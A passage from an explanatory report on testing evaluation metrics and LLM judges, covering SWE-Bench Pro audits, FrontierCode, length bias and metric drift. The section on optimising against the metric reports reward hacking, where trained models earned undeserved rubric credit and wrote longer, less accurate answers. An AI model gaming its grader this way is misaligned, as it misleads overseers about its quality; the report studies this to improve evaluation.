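Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests, and the researchers kept a new version only if the original human fix still passed and the unrepaired code still failed. They reran 2,186 patches from the benchmark's 30 best submissions, all of which had failed only the tests written for the fix. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% passed, mostly on five problems. The researchers inspected a few patches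 from each of the five. On four, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that were correct. If all of them were, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 problems, and 28 would change rank. An evaluator who uses the benchmark to choose between the best systems can't ignore errors of that size.

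### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and sorts the faults into four types.

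| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce details that the task doesn't specify | False rejects |
| An underspecified prompt leaves out requirements that a model could not reasonably infer | False rejects |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | False accepts |
| A misleading prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Mostly false rejects |

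An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two separate reviews examined only those. In the first, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers assessed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, which limits its influence on them.

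The engineers' and the agents' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This may be because a missing test, unlike an unfair one, produces no failure for an agent to investigate. The engineers also selected several faults for one task more often than the agents did. Both reviews would have missed any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

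Other auditors of the same 731 tasks reached different totals. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% for unfair tests alone. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, changing or removing 480 tasks (66%). For nearly half of these, the repair was to the grading setup, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. The percentage of "broken" tasks depends heavily on whether the auditor counts every flaw that needed work or only those likely to change a verdict.

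Dan and colleagues give examples of several faults. In one task, the instructions said to use a folder's name, so two models reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. In another task, the tests for a new cache (a store of recently used data) covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

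Auditors make mistakes too. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to flag 200 tasks in a late round of checks, and engineers who examined the flags rejected those on 45 tasks. In more than half of the rejected flags, the agents had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

### Choosing a remedy

If the test items are at fault, the remedy is to repair or remove them. When a test checked for something the instructions had left out, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions, but they never changed a test to fit the instructions. If the fault was in the tests, they usually discarded the task. After an edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a patch from the edited instructions alone, and the edit counted as successful only if that patch passed. This is a good check for any evaluation because it shows directly whether a competent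 person who understands the question can satisfy the metric. It also takes a lot of work, as 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

The 11 systems tested on the repaired version solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of its 642 tasks. Many of the failures that had made SWE-Bench Pro look difficult must therefore have come from faults in the benchmark. The best systems now score so close to the maximum that the full set barely separates them, although a subset of 51 hard tasks still does.

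Tightening a test to catch wrong outputs can make it reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how this risk arose in SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen SWE-bench Verified by adding tests that would catch more wrong patches. Its creators inspected all 500 problems and had to revise or remove the new tests for 53 of them, because those tests depended on how the reference solution happened to work. Loosening a test can make it accept wrong outputs. One of the tests that Claude Opus 5.5 relaxed for Aggarwal and Hu should have checked for a particular file path, but would now accept a wrong path that mentioned the program's name. An evaluator should try every repair on at least one wrong output and one correct output that differs from the reference.

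If the metric covers part of the criterion well and omits another part, it usually makes sense to keep it and add a second one. Tests take little effort to run and are a repeatable way to check whether code works, and the March study gives no evidence that maintainers would judge this better by reading the code. A team could keep the tests and have a maintainer review a sample of the patches that pass. Reporting the two results separately would show whether a new model writes more working code or tidier code.

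Changing the metric altogether is a bigger step, which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser matters such as style. Only patches that satisfy the blockers get a weighted score.

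Several kinds of grader apply these requirements. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. A program also runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Another check limits which files the patch may change, and an LLM judge assesses readability. A language model can adapt the tests to a patch that uses different names, so that fewer correct patches are rejected.

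In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it printed only the first line with the function and sent the rest directly to the same destination. The output was the same as if the function had printed every line, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's rubric because if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination and the rest to the old one.

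Task authors also had to test their own rubrics. They tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether it would fail. This repeats the search for false accepts and false rejects, but before release. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, though they describe it once as the rate of false accepts and once as the rate of all misclassifications.

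Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in that change. Maintainers in the March study similarly turned down almost a third of the human patches, so the fact that a patch was merged is evidence of its quality but a poor way to define quality.

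At the launch of FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. GPT-6 Astra had solved 96.9% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their metrics, so the metric can't explain the whole difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores, but the new benchmark clearly leaves more room to compare models.

The new metric needs the same scrutiny as the old one. Maintainers wrote the rubrics, which supports the first premise, but a rubric can leave out something that its author would object to in a real patch. The most direct test, similar to the March study, would have maintainers decide whether to merge new patches without seeing the rubric's verdicts. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to run such a test.

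An evaluator without the resources for any of this can narrow the claim from "resolves 70% of real software problems" to "passes the tests on 70% of SWE-bench Verified", which is true whatever maintainers think of the patches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around the 70% score in a sales presentation. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how much uncertainty remains. He also wants a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Other developers can't calculate such a score from OpenAI's two audits, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. They know that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken but can't use the audit to leave those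 tasks out.

Sometimes the metric and the experts disagree because the criterion itself was incomplete or wrong. If experts keep rejecting the filter assistant's answers because they don't tell the customer to turn off the water first, the problem may be that the criterion, "all the needed information", doesn't specify whether that step is needed. Whoever owns the criterion should decide and put the answer in writing. The criterion can also be loosened. A company whose engineers tidy up every patch anyway may decide that it only needs working code, in which case the tests were adequate all along. Such a decision is suspicious if it is made by people whose system would gain from it, after they have seen the scores. In either case, the old expert ratings were based on the old criterion, so the experts have to rate at least some of the outputs again before anyone can say whether the metric fits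 the new one.

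## Agreement for the wrong reason, and agreement that does not last

A metric can agree with experts because it measures something that accompanies the quality they are judging. Complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones, so a metric that mostly measures length will often agree with an expert who checks the facts. That agreement will end once a developer tells the assistant to write more.

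### Agreement that comes from length

In an invented example, experts rate how complete the filter assistant's answers are, and their ratings correlate at 0.60 with word count. Two LLM judges agree with the experts equally well, but one judge's ratings depend much more on length than the other's.

| Correlation | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| With the experts' ratings | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With length | 0.30 | 0.85 |
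| With the experts' ratings, holding length constant | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The simplest check is to compare the judges with a program that only counts words. The program's correlation with the experts is 0.60, higher than either judge's, so a correlation of 0.55 is no evidence that a judge notices missing facts. The last row is a partial correlation, which estimates how well two sets of scores would agree among answers of equal length. With m for the metric, e for the experts and l for length, it is:

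(r_me − r_ml × r_el) / √((1 − r_ml²) × (1 − r_el²))

For judge B, this gives (0.55 − 0.85 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.04 / 0.42 = 0.09, so nearly all of its agreement comes from length.

Real judges often pass this check. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, holding length constant changed one judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.275 to 0.265 and another's from 0.340 to 0.364. Length could not have explained much of the agreement, because it correlated at only 0.159 with the human ratings. The answers came from GPT-2, a small, old model, and averaged 130 characters, so the result may not hold for the long answers that current models write.

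A judge can also agree well with experts and still favour long answers more than they do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each answer and checking whether the difference grows with length. In its demonstration on simulated data with a built-in length bias, each extra 9.5 words raised the judge's score by 0.23 points relative to the human score. None of the earlier checks of agreement and reliability had detected the bias.

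When the judge compares pairs of answers, the evaluator can recalculate the results using only pairs of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this after a judge compared medical versions of several language models with the original models. One medical version won 75.3% of all comparisons but only 59.5% of those where the answers' lengths were within 20% of each other. There were at most 50 such pairs, so the margin of error is at least 14 points and the size of the drop is very uncertain.

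These corrections can also go too far, because some of the link between length and quality is legitimate. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two language models answer 24 exam questions and grade all the answers. Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored about the same, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges gave credit for covering the required points, which takes more words. If so, holding length constant would remove part of a genuine agreement. However, the comparison can't rule out a length bias, because no human marked the answers, and Sonnet 5's may have been slightly worse and gained a little from their length.

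HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100, so the adjustment widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from roughly 12 points to 16. Unlike Voorhees's length allowance, the adjustment doesn't depend on how many facts an answer needs.

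### Editing answers to test the metric

Statistics can't fully separate length from completeness when the two nearly always go together, but an evaluator can by editing answers. The table compares how a sound metric should respond to four edits with how a word counter would.

| Edit | Completeness score should | Score for "short and complete" should | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one vital fact | Fall | Fall | Falls |
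| Replace a vital fact with irrelevant text of the same length | Fall | Fall | Stays the same |
| Add irrelevant text | Stay the same | Fall | Rises |
| Paraphrase at the same length | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stays the same |

The word counter responds correctly to the deletion and the paraphrase, so those two edits don't reveal its flaw, but either replacing the fact or adding irrelevant text does. Edits also reveal problems unrelated to length. For example, when Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact from thousands of answers, the share of true claims hardly changed.

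*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises such tests in two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of answers whose score falls after a damaging edit. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score, in either direction, after a harmless edit. The evaluator needs both, because a metric that gives every answer the same score has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. The paper's own metrics, which combine several automatic scores to match human ratings, detected 81% to 98% of damaging edits, depending on the dataset. A language model devised these edits, so an evaluator who copies the method should have a person check a sample to confirm that the edits made the answers worse.

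*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) compares metrics without new human ratings. A language model rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination, and each metric scores the rewrites. The more closely a metric's scores follow the damage levels, the higher it ranks.

To test this ranking, Eigler and colleagues also ranked the metrics by their agreement with human ratings on existing datasets, and correlated the two rankings. For questions about regional knowledge in Czech and Slovak, the correlation reached 0.96. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model introduced the errors and how the researchers prompted it. Most translation datasets gave values between about 0.3 and 0.5. Translation from Czech to Ukrainian gave 0.79 to 0.95, partly because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic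 letters, which made it easy to recognise as a bad metric. Planted errors are therefore good for rejecting a metric that can't distinguish a paraphrase from a hallucination, but less reliable for choosing among decent metrics on a new task, perhaps because real systems make different mistakes from the planted ones.

### When the metric and the experts miss the same thing

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, deliberately damaged translations to test both the experts' ratings and the metrics. Starting with English documents translated into Korean by nine systems and one human, they made mixed versions in which the segments (sentences or paragraphs) came from different translators. In a mixed document, the level of politeness or the word for the same thing may change from one segment to the next. Ten professional translators saw the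 whole document and scored each segment out of 100.

The average score was 86.1 for the coherent documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones. The translators marked about as many errors in both, and no more of them where two segments met. But the incoherence was easy to notice. When three raters had to choose which of two matching passages, one from each kind of document, read like the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent one in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring procedure is at fault, because translators have no way to record a problem that lies between segments.

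None of the 14 automatic metrics distinguished the mixed documents from the coherent ones either. Six score each segment separately and could not have done so, but the other eight use the surrounding text. Every metric the researchers compared with the experts agreed more closely with the experts' ranking of the systems on the mixed documents than on the coherent ones. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would therefore have concluded that the metrics worked best on incoherent text. The study covers one pair of languages and one kind of incoherence, and other procedures may do better.

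### Can agreement with experts establish validity?

Many researchers treat agreement with human judgement as the decisive test of a metric. Eigler and colleagues call human judgement "the gold standard" because tasks such as summarising have no formal specification. They define a metric's quality as its correlation with human ratings. Researchers who follow Cronbach and Meehl also want a metric's scores to relate to other measures as expected.

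Kearns applies this to two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models' scores on the two should correlate with each other (convergent evidence), and more strongly than with scores on a geography or history quiz (discriminant evidence). Otherwise, the correlation may only show that some models are better at benchmarks in general. The terms come from Campbell and Fiske (1959).

Language models' scores correlate strongly across tests of different abilities, as well as across tests of the same ability. Kearns describes one analysis of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and another of 591 models in which it was 0.73. A likely reason is that larger models do better at almost everything, so an apparent "reasoning ability" may mostly reflect a model's size, much as judge B's scores mostly reflect length. Kearns's statistical model takes size into account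 when estimating separate abilities, and it predicted results on new benchmarks better than the existing method based on size.

For the filter assistant, the evaluator could check that a judge's completeness scores correlate more strongly with the experts' completeness ratings and with a count of the listed facts than with ratings of politeness. If the scores follow politeness just as closely, the judge may be responding to a general impression. The experts' ratings need the same check. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists' ratings of a harm's severity and likelihood were almost interchangeable.

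A good argument for relying on agreement is that someone has to decide which relationships to expect. Complete answers may well be more polite, for example, and only people who know the task can say how strong that link should be. Even Eigler and colleagues, whose method avoids new human ratings, had to use old ones to show that it worked. A metric chosen purely for agreement can also be useful. Ryan and colleagues built one to match the true success scores of an airline assistant on 25 tasks, then used it to improve the assistant's instructions. Success on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Using the true scores directly raised it to 68%. With so few tasks, this shows only that the metric was roughly as useful as the true scores.

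Agreement with experts can be enough to validate a metric when the experts' decision is itself the success criterion, as when a maintainer decides whether to merge a patch, and the metric will only score outputs like those in the test. For a quality such as completeness or coherence, agreement is necessary but not enough. The translation experiment shows that experts' ratings can fail to reflect the quality an evaluator wants to measure, and more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the omission. The other evidence also helps predict how a metric will perform when the outputs change. Judges A and B agree with the experts equally well today, but only A is likely to keep doing so if the assistant starts writing longer answers.

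### Optimising against the metric

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training an AI system to score well on a metric is an extreme case, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the quality the metric is meant to measure.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this during training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to earn high rubric scores on medical and science questions. One LLM judge applied the rubric, and three stronger judges from different companies later checked its verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit all three stronger judges rejected.

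| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of medical rubric items. By the end of training, most of the credit it newly awarded was undeserved, which the earlier agreement rate did not predict. It often gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement.

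The problem remained with the stronger judge because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After training on medical questions, LLM judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. LLM judges usually favour long answers, and the trained model's were much longer, so their preference for the original model is fairly convincing. However, all the judges were language models, and the researchers trained only one model per setting.

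Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, used human raters instead. Their metric scores lesson plans from an AI tutor. Each plan has five activities, and the tutor makes five choices for each, such as how much guidance to give. The metric compares every choice with a description of the learner and averages the results into a score from −1 to 1. The researchers replaced the 30 lowest-scoring plans with plans from a model trained to maximise the metric. Thirty-one educators rated both sets without knowing what had changed.

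The metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. The description of the learner is fixed, so the metric favours the same choices in all five activities, even though a real learner makes progress between them. The trained model repeated its choices five times in every plan, and many educators complained of monotony.

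This shows that optimising a metric can do harm, but not that agreement declined, because the metric and the educators did not agree to begin with (ρ = −0.15). Nine in ten of the original ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation for the metric to match. The trained model's explanations had also become generic and hardly mentioned the learner, so repetition may account for only part of the fall in ratings.

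A system can be optimised for a metric without training. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system for answering medical questions whose developers added a target length to its instructions in response to HealthBench Professional's length penalty. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which by itself is worth about 4.7 points. They also told the system never to cut content such as doses and warning signs. If it obeys, the penalty has had its intended effect, but only doctors checking the shortened answers could confirm that nothing important was lost.

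### Better outputs, new tasks and changing criteria

Agreement can also decay when nobody optimises against the metric. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. On mathematics problems, judges trained on the answers of older models, which were right 17–26% of the time, all did worse on the answers of newer models, which were right 42–50% of the time. Retraining on the newer answers consistently helped, so part of the problem was that the judges had learned from outdated examples, though wrong answers from a better model may also be harder to recognise. By contrast, judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones.

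The task can also change, for example when the company starts selling a filter that customers have to clean instead of replace. Singh and colleagues found that all their judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. Changing the grader has a similar effect, as Ryan and colleagues report that metrics built with one language model did worse when another model applied them. They advise rebuilding a metric when switching to a better model.

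Finally, the experts may change their minds about what they want. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in 2024. They observed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. An expert might accept the first 50 answers about changing a filter, read one that warns the customer to turn off the water, and from then on reject answers without the warning. The metric would then seem to get worse halfway through the sample, although neither it nor the assistant had changed. The evaluator can detect this by slipping some of the early answers back in at the end. If the expert now rejects several that passed before, and gives the same missing requirement as the reason, the criterion has probably shifted.

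### When to test again

The evaluator should repeat the comparison with experts whenever one of these things changes, but the amount of work differs.

| What has changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The assistant, especially after tuning against the metric | Experts rate a random sample of new answers, plus some whose metric scores rose most |
| The questions, products or users | Experts rate answers to the new kinds of question |
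| The judge's model or instructions | The new judge grades the edited answers and those the experts have already rated |
| The success criterion | Experts rate old answers again |

Testing a new judge takes the least effort, since the experts' ratings already exist and a program can run the test before every update. Checks need to be frequent during training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's score on HealthBench, which played no part in training, peaked at step 200. By step 450, that score had lost a quarter of its gain, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues could have kept the better version from step 200 by watching the HealthBench score.

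Some changes go unnoticed, so the evaluator also needs a small regular check. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which auditors check both an LLM judge and human reviewers. The judge was more accurate on some qualities and the reviewers on others, and this changed over time, so the paper recommends keeping both, along with the audit.

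With 100 fresh answers in each check, an evaluator will usually detect a fall in agreement from 85% to 70% but miss a fall to 80%. Combining several checks helps detect a slow decline.
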